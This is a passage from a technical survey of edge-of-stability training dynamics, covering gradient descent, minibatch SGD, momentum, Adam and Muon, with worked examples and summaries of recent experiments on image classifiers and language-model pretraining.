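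The derivation is informal, however. It assumes that the oscillation is fast compared with everything else, and it does not specify how long a period to average over. In the experiments, the central flow's predictions became less accurate as the learning rate rose. At very high learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged partway through training, which never happens under the central flow. Large spikes and terms beyond third order also made the predictions less accurate, and both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

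The theory also needs the network to be smooth. In experiments that gradually changed the activation function from GELU, which is smooth, to ReLU, which has a corner at zero, the approximation got worse. Computing the flow requires third derivatives of the loss, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of unstable directions, so all the tests used small networks and datasets. The paper predicts similar accuracy at larger scales because the edge of stability looks the same there, which is plausible but untested. It does not cover momentum or minibatches.

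### Penalising the squared gradient

An earlier correction to gradient flow does not involve oscillations at all. Barrett and Dherin proposed it in 2021, and Smith and colleagues derived a version for minibatches in the same year. The idea is to find a modified loss L̃ whose gradient flow lands where a finite step of gradient descent lands. Following dw/dt = −∇L̃ for a time η moves the weights by

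−η∇L̃ + (η²/2)H∇L

to second order in η, where H is the Hessian. Setting this equal to −η∇L gives ∇L̃ = ∇L + (η/2)H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖²,

L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

So finite steps behave like gradient flow with a penalty on the squared gradient.

On a quadratic with curvature S, one step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by exp(−ηS) and the modified flow by exp(−ηS − (ηS)²/2). With ηS = 0.1 the three factors are 0.9000, 0.9048 and 0.9003, so the modified flow's penalty removes almost all of gradient flow's error. With ηS = 2 they are −1, 0.14 and 0.02. Gradient descent bounces across the minimum forever with the same amplitude, but both flows move x steadily towards the minimum, and the penalty only speeds this up. Higher-order corrections don't help, because a continuous path in one dimension cannot jump across the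 minimum. The flows therefore lack the bouncing that pushes the sharpness back down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the three flows on a convolutional network. In the stable regime, plain gradient flow was already close to gradient descent, and the penalty brought it slightly closer. At the edge of stability, gradient flow drifted far from gradient descent with or without the penalty, but the central flow did not. Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arose in this second regime.

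They also question some evidence that seems to favour the penalty. Other researchers had found that adding it explicitly to the loss can help full-batch training generalise as well as minibatch training does. But an explicit penalty also changes when the weights start to oscillate. If its coefficient is η/4, a quadratic becomes unstable when

ηS + (ηS)²/2 > 2

that is, when S exceeds about 1.24/η instead of 2/η. At η = 0.01 the ceiling on the sharpness drops from 200 to about 124. In their experiments the sharpness did settle at the lower ceiling. The better generalisation might therefore come from lower sharpness, in which case it says little about whether ordinary gradient descent has such a penalty built in.

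### Proofs near a minimum

Rigorous results exist for simpler settings. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) study a loss with four weights, (1 − xyzw)²/2. They start with x = z and y = w, and gradient descent preserves both equalities. With positive weights, the minima form the curve xy = 1, along which the sharpness is 2(x² + y²) and takes every value from 4 upwards. For small enough η and a sizeable region of starting points, they prove that gradient descent converges to a minimum whose sharpness is less than 2/η by at most 20η/3.

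Every point on the curve has zero loss, but the learning rate almost entirely determines which one the weights reach. For losses with only two factors, such as (1 − uw)², the final sharpness is often well below 2/η.

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves a more general result about overparameterised networks, whose minima form continuous sets. Suppose η is exactly 2/S at some minimum, where the descent lemma no longer guarantees progress. Gradient descent converges to a minimum from any starting point close enough to this minimum if the loss has a single sharpest direction at each point of the set and positive curvature in every direction that leads off it. The sharpness must also change along the set at the chosen minimum.

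A last condition, on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss, ensures that a stable bounce between two points can exist. In one dimension, it holds if, for example, the fourth derivative is negative. The valley walls are then less steep than a quadratic's, so a large jump across the valley is followed by a smaller one. While the weights bounce, they also drift along the set of minima by −ηx²∇S every two steps, where ∇S is taken along the set. Self-stabilization predicts exactly the same drift.

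Gan's theorem makes part of the theory more rigorous, but covers only the end of training. At a minimum, ∇L is zero, so α is also zero and the loss no longer pushes the sharpness up. The central flow is most useful earlier, when the loss is still falling and α is positive. Gan also points out that no one has explained from first principles why networks satisfy the derivative condition, although the available evidence suggests they do.

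### Why the sharpness rises

All of these results depend on the sharpness reaching 2/η, and researchers do not know why this happens in ordinary networks. The central flow takes α as an input from the network and works for either sign. If moving down the loss usually lowered the sharpness, a run that started below the threshold would stay there, and full-batch training would lower the loss at every step.

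In experiments, the sharpness rises further with more training data and in deeper networks, according to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025). Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists proofs of progressive sharpening for two-layer linear networks and for models that are quadratic in their weights. It also connects the rise in sharpness to feature learning, in which a network's internal representations adapt to the task. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (October 2026) proves that sharpness can rise past 2/η in a very small classifier with a ReLU unit. The sharpness rises because, as the weights change, some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves most. The proof requires a learning rate of at least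 0.9 and starting weights within narrow ranges, so the same mechanism may not operate in larger networks.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, looked for the cause of the rise in sharpness by varying the optimiser. They trained three network architectures on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, large enough to keep the noise low, and used ten optimisers that differ in how they weight past gradients. After they rescaled the learning rates to account for the total weight each optimiser gives a gradient, the sharpness followed almost the same curve for every optimiser until it neared the edge of stability. The curve differed between architectures. This is good evidence that the rise comes from the network and its loss rather than the optimiser.

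Lee and Lee also report that the sharpness does not always rise, since at low learning rates it ended below its initial value. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the runs with the lowest learning rates covered only the beginning of the gradient flow path, where Cohen and colleagues also saw a brief dip. At η = 10⁻⁷, for example, 200,000 steps of plain SGD cover the same stretch of gradient flow as two steps at η = 0.01. The sharpness might well have risen if those runs had continued.

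## Minibatch SGD in image classifiers

When each step uses a small random batch, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η. Training can still be on the verge of instability, because each step follows the loss of a single batch, which tends to curve more along that step than the full loss does. Experiments also suggest that most of a typical step moves the weights back and forth across a valley in the loss, while a small remainder produces the lasting decrease.

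### The curvature of each batch's own loss

Suppose there are two weights and two batches, with losses x₁² and x₂². The batch Hessians are diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2). The full loss is the average, (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which has a sharpness of 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. An SGD step on the first batch multiplies x₁ by 1 − 2η and leaves x₂ unchanged, and a step on the second batch does the same to x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. SGD is therefore stable only up to η = 1. At η = 1.5, every full-batch step multiplies both weights by −1/2, while every SGD step multiplies one of them by −2.

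Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure of curvature that captures this. With g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian of batch B's own loss,

Batch Sharpness = E[g_B · H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

This is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, weighted toward batches with large gradients. In the example it is 2, which equals 2/η at η = 1, exactly the learning rate at which SGD becomes unstable.

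The threshold is 2/η for the same reason as before. If the batch loss is quadratic, a step changes it by −η‖g_B‖² + (η²/2) g_B · H_B g_B, and this change is positive on average when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η. Above the threshold, a step overshoots so far that on average it raises the loss on the batch used to compute it.

SGD can converge even when Batch Sharpness is above 2/η. In a model with one weight, where each batch's loss has curvature h of 1 or 3 with equal probability and a minimum at zero, Batch Sharpness is (1 + 27)/(1 + 9) = 2.8. The mean squared distance from the minimum shrinks as long as the average of (1 − ηh)² is below 1, which holds for η < 0.8, or 2/η > 2.5. At η = 0.75, SGD therefore converges, although 2/η is about 2.67 and Batch Sharpness is above it.

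Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that batch gradients grow exponentially on a quadratic once Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η plus a correction proportional to η. The theorem seems to need another condition, because multiplying both curvatures by 100 and dividing η by 100 makes the correction negligible while the run stays stable.

*Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) defines Batch Sharpness differently, as the average over batches of the ratio g_B · H_B g_B / ‖g_B‖². This gives 2 in the one-weight example, below the true threshold of 2.5. So neither definition gives an exact threshold when curvature varies a lot between batches, and the evidence for Batch Sharpness is mainly experimental.

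### What settles at 2/η

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a squared-error loss. They varied the batch size and the learning rate η. Batch Sharpness rose early in training and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size. The sharpness of the full loss stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, which was lower still for smaller batches. Above some critical batch size, the sharpness of the full loss approached its full-batch value.

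Batch Sharpness is an average over batches, but each SGD step uses only one. Occasionally, several unusually sharp batches came up in a row and the weights overshot. The loss then spiked, and Batch Sharpness dropped before rising toward 2/η again. Andreyev and Beneventano call these events catapults.

### Telling noise from instability

A jagged loss curve is weak evidence of instability, because minibatch noise makes the loss go up and down at any fixed learning rate η. Andreyev and Beneventano show that the ratio E[g_B · H g_B]/‖∇L‖², where g_B is the minibatch gradient and H is the Hessian of the full loss, is close to 2/η whenever the weights oscillate, whatever the cause. On a quadratic, the ratio equals 2/η exactly when the expected change in the full loss is zero.

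The noisy quadratic with η = 0.1, h = 1 and σ² = 1 shows the difference. Its stationary variance is 0.053, so averaging the numerator and denominator of the second ratio over a settled run gives 1.053/0.053 = 20, which is 2/η. But every batch has curvature 1, so Batch Sharpness is 1, and the learning rate could rise almost twentyfold before the run became unstable.

Andreyev and Beneventano tell the two kinds of oscillation apart by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through training. This widens a noise-driven oscillation, which soon settles at its new size, but sets off a catapult if the run is at the edge of instability. In their experiments, catapults followed only when they made the change after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η.

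They repeated the test on 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Raising η caused a catapult, after which Batch Sharpness settled at the new, lower threshold. Lowering η let Batch Sharpness rise again. Changing the batch size is a more telling test because it changes neither the full loss nor 2/η. Shrinking the batch immediately raised Batch Sharpness and caused a catapult, even though the sharpness of the full loss had stayed below 2/η. Enlarging the batch lowered Batch Sharpness, which then began to rise.

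This is strong evidence that the curvature of individual batches limits training in these networks. The experiments cover only image classification, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They mainly use fixed learning rates and do not include momentum or adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

### How far below 2/η?

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers an explanation of the gap between full-loss sharpness and 2/η that builds on self-stabilisation, the process by which oscillation along the sharpest direction pushes the sharpness down. With x for the displacement along that direction and y for the excess of the sharpness over 2/η, as before, minibatch noise ζ enters the equation for x:

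x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

The sharpness can stay level only if x² averages 2α/‖∇S‖², as in the full-batch case. Noise now supplies some of that oscillation, so instability has to supply less, and the balance shifts to a sharpness at which x would shrink if there were no noise. Setting the average growth of x² to zero gives the gap

ΔS ≈ ησ_u²‖∇S‖²/(4α)

Here σ_u² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction, ‖∇S‖ measures how strongly the sharpness changes as the weights move, and α is the rate at which moving down the loss raises the sharpness. With the earlier illustrative values of η = 0.01, α = 50 and ‖∇S‖ = 1,000, a noise variance of 0.2 lowers the sharpness from 200 to about 190.

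The variance is proportional to 1/B for independently drawn examples, so the gap should be too if α and ‖∇S‖ do not depend on the batch size B. The main test used a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The fitted gap was proportional to B^−1.27 instead of B^−1. In a convolutional network, the gap at a batch size of 50 was much larger, about 71.

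The mismatch in the exponent is less serious than it looks, because it amounts to less than half a point of sharpness at B = 1,000. Scaling the gap of 17 at B = 50 down by a factor of 20 predicts a gap of 0.85, and the measured gap was 0.4. A more important limitation is that the paper tests how the gap scales but not its absolute size, because the predicted size is too sensitive to the measurement of α.

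Andreyev and Beneventano, by contrast, found no power law in the gap. They measured it from 2/η, whereas *SGD at the Edge of Stability* measures it from the sharpness that full-batch training reaches. At B = 1,000, the sharpness is 207.4, which is above 2/η = 200, so the gap measured from 2/η is negative there and cannot follow a power law.

The experiments also seem to conflict with the formula's explanation of why SGD lowers the sharpness. In the formula, the effect of the noise depends only on its variance along the sharpest direction, so adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients should also lower the sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano tried this, in a comparison with SGD at a batch size of 16, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. It settled below 2/η only when the noise came from randomly reweighting the examples, which changes the Hessian at each step as well as the gradient. However,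 the Gaussian noise they describe was either equal in all directions or matched to SGD's variance for each weight separately, and both kinds could put much less noise along the sharpest direction than SGD does. A fairer test would use Gaussian noise with the same variance along that direction, σ_u², as SGD's noise.

### Momentum

With the full batch, momentum raises the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. With small batches, momentum lowers the limit. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that Batch Sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η in this case. At η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, these levels are 950 for the full batch and 50 for small batches, compared with 500 without momentum.

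The difference comes from how successive gradients add up in the velocity. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, the gradient along the sharpest direction changes sign at every step, so the sum is g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1 + β), and momentum shortens the step. Noise from separate batches does not cancel this way. Each batch gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps, by a total of η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times that gradient, or 10η times when β is 0.9.

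For a single weight, Andreyev and colleagues derive the largest stable learning rate exactly. If the batch curvatures have mean a and variance s²,

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β))

In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, the mean a is 2 and the variance s² is 1. Momentum of 0.9 lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.8 to 0.33. If every batch had curvature 2 instead, the same momentum would raise the limit from 1 to 1.9.

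On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the lower plateau appeared at batch sizes of up to about 16. Larger batches gave intermediate values, and Andreyev and colleagues place much of practical CIFAR-10 training in this range. At a batch size of 16, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through a run caused a catapult. Andreyev and colleagues tested networks up to the size of ResNet-18 and have not proved that Batch Sharpness governs stability with momentum.

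### Cross-entropy loss

The experiments on Batch Sharpness used squared error, but most classifiers use cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, both the curvature and the noise shrink as the network becomes confident in the right answers, so a run can leave the edge of stability by fitting its data. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens for linear classifiers at any learning rate, if the classes are linearly separable with a margin γ > 0.

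They call a region of weights stable if the expected step lowers the full loss everywhere in it. SGD enters this region with high probability. An unlucky batch can push it out again, but it returns within a bounded number of steps, and exits become rarer as the loss falls. For K classes, inputs of length at most 1 and weights that start at zero, the lowest expected loss over the first t steps is at most

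(K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/B)²) / (γ²ηt)

With ten classes, a margin of 0.1, η = 10 and B = 100, the bound is 0.16 after 10,000 steps and 0.02 after 100,000, compared with an initial loss of 2.3. The loss may still rise many times during training.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues extend the analysis to two-layer networks, but only for activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1 and never falls below some constant greater than 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the margin. For a margin of 0.1, the slope has to stay above 0.91, which makes the network almost linear. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks, where the slope is zero for negative inputs to a unit.

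### Bouncing between valley walls

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. They computed the full training loss at ten points along the straight line between the weights before and after each step. For most steps, the loss fell and then rose along this line. They concluded that SGD jumps between the walls of a valley of the loss surface and stays well above the floor.

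With the full batch, successive gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions after about 20 steps. With minibatches they were much less opposed, and after 40 steps the weights had moved 1.7 units from the start, compared with 1.4 for the full batch. SGD rarely crossed a barrier, meaning a point on the line between the weights before and after a step where the loss is higher than at both ends. In VGG-11, it crossed a barrier in none of the 450 steps in the first and tenth epochs, 5 in the 25th and 13 in the 100th.

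Noise alone can make the loss dip between two successive weight settings in a stable run, so a dip is not by itself a sign of instability. On a quadratic, the lowest point on the line between them is a fraction g_B · ∇L/(η g_B · H g_B) of the way along the step. Once the expected loss has stopped changing, averaging the numerator and denominator separately gives a fraction of one half.

Xing and colleagues also found that the loss at the lowest point on each line rose and fell from step to step, and inferred that the valley floor has barriers that SGD passes over. That inference is weaker, because each line passes through the valley at a different distance from the floor in the other directions, so the lowest points would vary even in a smooth bowl.

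### Removing the sharpest directions

If most of a step goes into bouncing, we should be able to remove the bouncing and keep the progress. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) tested this. Earlier work had found that the gradient during training lies mostly along the few sharpest directions of the loss, which suggested learning takes place there. Song and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences, all with a batch size of 50. They took the ten sharpest directions for the images and the two sharpest for the sentences, matching the number of classes.

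Song and colleagues first trained with ordinary SGD, then kept only the part of each update along these directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part, training was about as effective as before, even though they had discarded most of the update. They saw similar behaviour at the edge of stability, with momentum and with adaptive optimisers.

In the full-batch example, oscillation along the sharpest direction adds 4 to the average squared gradient. If the valley floor has a slope of 0.5, removing that direction from each step cuts the average squared step length by 94 per cent but does not reduce progress along the floor.

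The gradient can align with sharp directions without instability. On a quadratic loss with curvatures of 100 and 1, if the noise covariance equals the Hessian, the weights spread equally in both directions, but the average squared gradient is 10,000 times larger in the sharper one.

Later experiments gave similar results. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), several workers train separately and periodically average their weights. Training with the sharp directions removed from the updates closely matched ordinary training and was sometimes slightly faster, while updates along only the sharp directions made the loss stall or diverge. After 4,000 steps of SGD, *BSFA* (2025) separately rescaled the part of each update along the sharp directions and the rest of the update. Rescaling the sharp part affected stability but had little effect on training speed, while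 rescaling the rest had a marked effect on speed.

Only a small part of a typical step produces lasting descent, at least once training is well under way. The rest of the step may still affect where the weights end up, because the oscillation limits the sharpness and removing it may remove that limit. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left between 1 and 20 of the sharpest directions out of the updates from the first step onward. Accuracy often matched or exceeded SGD's, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early in training.

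The bouncing may also affect which examples a network learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a network with the full batch to tell cars from trucks, and split the run in two when the sharpness reached 2/η. One copy kept its learning rate and stayed at the edge, while the other halved it, which let the sharpness rise freely for a while. After equal training (learning rate times steps), the copy at the edge had a lower loss on mislabelled images and on images altered to be extreme examples of their class. It had a higher loss on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes.

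## Pretraining language models with Adam and Muon

Unlike the image-classifier experiments, language-model pretraining rarely repeats data or uses plain SGD. The optimisers Adam and Muon change the direction of each step as well as its length, so the average update can point in a direction that increases the loss even when the average gradient equals the true gradient.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If each batch is a fresh random sample from a fixed mixture of web pages, books, code and so on, then the relevant loss is the expected loss over that mixture:

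L(w) = E[−ln p(next token | preceding text)]

The average update of plain SGD would still be −η∇L. The model never gets to fit a finite training set perfectly, so the noise does not die away. (If the developers change the mixture partway through, L changes too.)

### How Adam can go uphill

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

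v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so most implementations scale them up early in training. Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, though β₂ = 0.95 is common for language models.

If v were fixed, Adam would multiply the gradient by a fixed positive matrix, and L would still be a Lyapunov function for small enough steps, as in the first section. But v includes the current gradient, so a batch with an unusually large gradient also shrinks its own step.

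In the extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0, the update is just the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for one weight is +4 on a quarter of batches and −1 on the rest. Its mean is +0.25, so the weight should decrease. But its sign averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so sign descent increases both the weight and the loss. A smaller learning rate only slows the increase. A larger batch helps, and averaging three independent draws is enough here, because the averaged gradient is positive 58 per cent of the time.

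Adam lies between this extreme and a fixed rescaling. With the same gradients and no momentum, its average step is 0.11η downhill as β₂ approaches 1 and 0.08η downhill at β₂ = 0.95. As β₂ decreases further, the average step turns uphill somewhere between 0.85 and 0.80.

When large gradients are rarer, Adam can move a weight uphill overall even at a higher β₂. Without momentum, a single step moves a weight by at most η/√(1 − β₂), or about 4.5η at β₂ = 0.95, however large the gradient is. If the gradient is +1,000 once every 500 steps and −1 otherwise, its mean is about +1. At β₂ = 0.95, Adam moves the weight about 4.5η downhill on the rare step and a total of about 315η uphill over the other 499. At β₂ = 0.999, the large gradient affects v for long enough to keep the other steps small, and the weight moves downhill overall.

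Reddi, Kale and Kumar published the best-known example of this kind in 2018. The loss for a number x between −1 and 1 cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. The average slope is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam instead ends at x = 1, the worst point. For C = 3 and learning rate η, the three steps in each cycle settle to roughly −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η. They also showed that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum.

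Zhang and co-authors replied that this argument depends on choosing the problem after the settings are fixed, whereas people training a network have a fixed problem and can tune the settings. They proved that with β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ close enough to 1 for the problem, Adam converges to a region around the points where the gradient is zero. The size of this region depends on the gradient noise. In the C = 3 example, setting β₂ = 0.999 reverses the drift, so x moves about 0.52η downhill per cycle. Adam still has no guarantee that holds for every problem at fixed settings, but its failures come from a short memory combined with rare, large gradients, and a longer memory or larger batches make them less likely.

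How closely Adam resembles sign descent depends on how noisy the gradient is. If a weight's gradient stays the same from batch to batch, m/√v is ±1 and every step has length η, as in sign descent. If the gradient is pure independent noise, averaging with β₁ = 0.9 cancels most of it, and the typical step is about 0.23η.

Most language models use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that bypasses the rescaling and simply subtracts ηλw at each step. With v held fixed, and leaving out ε, the combined update follows the rescaled gradient of

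L(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ √vᵢ wᵢ²

So the penalty is weaker on weights with small gradients. v changes during training, and the penalty changes with it, so AdamW does not minimise the loss plus any fixed penalty.

### Oscillation without noise

On a quadratic, Adam can hover at the edge of stability, but full-batch gradient descent cannot, because the curvature never changes. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, attribute Adam's behavior to feedback through v. Stability depends on the rescaled curvature, which is h/√v for a single weight with curvature h. If this is too high, the weight overshoots, its gradients grow, and v rises until the rescaled curvature comes down. If it is low, the gradients shrink, v decays, and the rescaled curvature goes back up.

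With a single weight x, curvature h, no momentum and negligible ε, each Adam step multiplies x by 1 − ηh/√v. When this factor is −1, the size of the gradient stays constant, so √v = h|x|, and x jumps between η/2 and −η/2 whatever the curvature is. With β₁ = 0.9, it jumps between η/38 and −η/38. This oscillation repeats exactly and involves no minibatch noise, but it still shrinks when η is lowered. For the case without momentum, Fong and Yang prove that the rescaled curvature can't stay above or below the stability threshold by any fixed margin, so Adam keeps returning to the threshold.

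Real networks trained with the full batch behaved similarly. In several architectures, successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions for thousands of steps while the loss kept falling. The loss at the midpoint between successive weight settings was usually lower than the recorded loss. Without momentum, the midpoint loss in a fully connected network was about half the recorded loss, and with β₁ = 0.9 it was about two-thirds. As with plain gradient descent, the slow movement of the centre of the oscillation accounts for the progress.

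The largest network was GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, trained on only 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used some or all of these sequences. The table shows the median cosine between successive gradients, which were always computed on all 64. A cosine of −1 means the gradient completely reversed direction.

| Sequences per step | No momentum (β₂ = 0.95) | β₁ = 0.9 (β₂ = 0.999) |
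| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| 32 | −0.94 | +0.18 |
| 16 | −0.79 | +0.63 |
| 8 | −0.44 | +0.83 |

So noise alone weakens the reversal slowly, but noise and momentum together remove it. Reversal was also rare with the full batch at β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the usual settings for language models. After step 8,000, at most 5 per cent of steps had a cosine below −0.5. Ordinary pretraining is therefore unlikely to show such a clear reversal, though it could still be close to instability.

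Adam's feedback also changes how the edge of stability affects the loss. For plain gradient descent, the central flow treats 2/η as a fixed ceiling on the sharpness. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, point out that v grows with the oscillation, which raises the ceiling on the unscaled sharpness. In their experiment with RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, the rescaled sharpness stayed near its threshold while the unscaled sharpness kept rising. Adaptive methods can therefore enter sharper regions than gradient descent at the same η, but they take smaller steps there.

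Their model represents two successive weight settings as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's centre and extent in continuous time. It tracked full-batch Adam and seven other optimisers much better than a flow without oscillation did.

### Testing for the edge in pretraining

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the edge of stability in pretraining runs that used minibatches and AdamW. With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss does not determine stability, so they defined the edge by comparing the real run with a quadratic version of it.

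They stop at a checkpoint, replace each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation there, and hold v fixed. They then run AdamW on these quadratics from the checkpoint at several learning rates, using the same sequence of batches each time. In one illustration, the quadratic run was as stable as the real one at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the training rate was close to the limit. In the main experiments, they count a checkpoint as at the edge if the lowest rate that diverges is within 10 per cent of the training rate. For plain full-batch gradient descent, this definition reduces to the usual threshold of 2/η.

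The test needs a correction for negative curvature. If the loss has negative curvature −a in some direction, gradient descent on the quadratic multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 + ηa at every step. The quadratic run then diverges at any learning rate, even though the real run does not. Cai and colleagues call this regime the edge of convexity when the negative curvature is small compared with the largest positive curvature. Before testing for the edge of stability, they estimate the most negative curvature and add just enough positive curvature in every direction to cancel it.

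Small negative curvature has a large effect with Adam. At β₁ = 0.9 and without batch noise, the largest rescaled curvature at the edge is 38/η. If the most negative curvature is 5 per cent of that size, then under a quadratic approximation the displacement along it grows by about 48 per cent per step and is almost 20,000 times larger after 25 steps. Real training does not show this growth, so the approximation can be badly wrong within a few dozen steps.

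Negative curvature was difficult to measure. Across ten batches at the same checkpoint, the sharpest directions were nearly the same, but the most negatively curved directions were almost perpendicular to one another. The negative curvature measured on a single batch is therefore mostly specific to that batch. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing a fresh batch at every step of the estimate.

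The test is approximate. The correction raises the largest curvature by up to about a tenth in a typical case, which lowers the estimated limit by a similar amount. But each simulation lasts only 25 or 50 steps and counts as diverging only if the displacement reaches 10⁵, so it can miss slow divergence. The results can show that a run is near the limit, but if the difference is a few per cent, they probably can't show which side it is on.

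### What the pretraining runs showed

Cai and colleagues tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. Their models had 43, 104, 344 and 787 million parameters, and most runs used the smallest. The usual schedule raised the learning rate briefly, held it constant for most of the run, and lowered it over the last 20 per cent of steps.

For each of the three larger models, they tried eight peak learning rates and tested ten checkpoints per run while the rate was constant. At the three lowest peak rates, 54 of the 90 checkpoints were at the edge of stability, and 79 met the criterion for the edge of convexity. This is good evidence that both conditions are common in pretraining at this scale.

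Useful learning rates could exceed the edge, however. For the 787-million-parameter model, the best peak rate was 0.0025. At that rate and the four higher ones, the training rate was clearly above the estimated limit at 44 of 50 checkpoints. Much higher rates did hurt, with a higher final loss at 0.04. The quadratic run diverged at every rate tested.

The loss can still fall when some curvature is negative, since moving along a direction of negative curvature lowers it. But the weights have not settled in a bowl. The stationary covariance from the noisy quadratic does not exist in such a direction, so it cannot describe the distribution of all the weights during pretraining.

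Batch size clearly affected whether the 43-million-parameter model trained at the edge. With batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, the model was at the edge for most of training. With batches of 256, the quadratic run did not diverge at any tested rate from step 3,600 onwards. That run also had a lower learning rate, because Cai and colleagues scaled the rate with the square root of the batch size. The lower rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same model was at the edge before decay in another run with a peak rate of only 0.0005.

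Across five text datasets, the batch size at which the edge appeared correlated strongly (0.95) with the critical batch size, the largest batch that still gave close to the best final loss. With only five datasets, this correlation is suggestive at most. Neither batch size was consistently larger.

Cutting the learning rate usually took the run away from the edge. With a peak rate of 0.002, runs that cut the rate to 60, 45 or 30 per cent of the peak never returned to the edge in the checkpoints tested. If nothing else had changed, a cut to 60 per cent would have left the limit 1.67 times as high as the new rate. The median ratio was only 1.3, so the limit seems to have fallen after the cut. This resembles full-batch gradient descent, where the sharpness rises until it reaches the new threshold, but here it had not risen that far by the end of the run.

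Runs with higher peak rates were more likely to return to the edge. After a cut to 70 per cent, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were at the edge when the peak rate was 0.008, compared with 7 at 0.004 and none at 0.0005. The negative curvature also weakened during gradual decay, from about 9 per cent of the largest positive curvature to 3 per cent or less.

### Muon

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It replaces the gradient matrix, whose singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. In practice it uses a fast approximation and momentum, and AdamW updates the weights unsuited to this treatment.

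With the full gradient G, a small enough step along −UVᵀ always lowers the loss, because the inner product of UVᵀ with G is the sum of G's singular values. This guarantee doesn't hold for minibatches. For a matrix with one entry, UVᵀ is the sign of the gradient, so in the example with gradients of +4 and −1, Muon without momentum also raises the loss.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, separate the two effects of a step without momentum. Let N be the sum of the singular values of the full gradient, and let ρ be the fraction of the possible first-order descent that survives the batch noise. Then the expected change in loss is

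−ηρN + (η²/2)sN

where s measures the curvature along the step. With the full gradient ρ is 1, and in the one-entry example it is −0.5. The expected change is zero when s = 2ρ/η. In their experiments on small networks, larger batches gave a larger ρ.

A language model with 130 million parameters was trained on 5.23 billion tokens at four peak learning rates. The curvature s stayed close to 2ρ/η, so the expected change in loss at each step was near zero, and at several checkpoints it was positive. The validation loss still kept falling. Runs with a billion parameters and about 40 billion tokens showed the same pattern.

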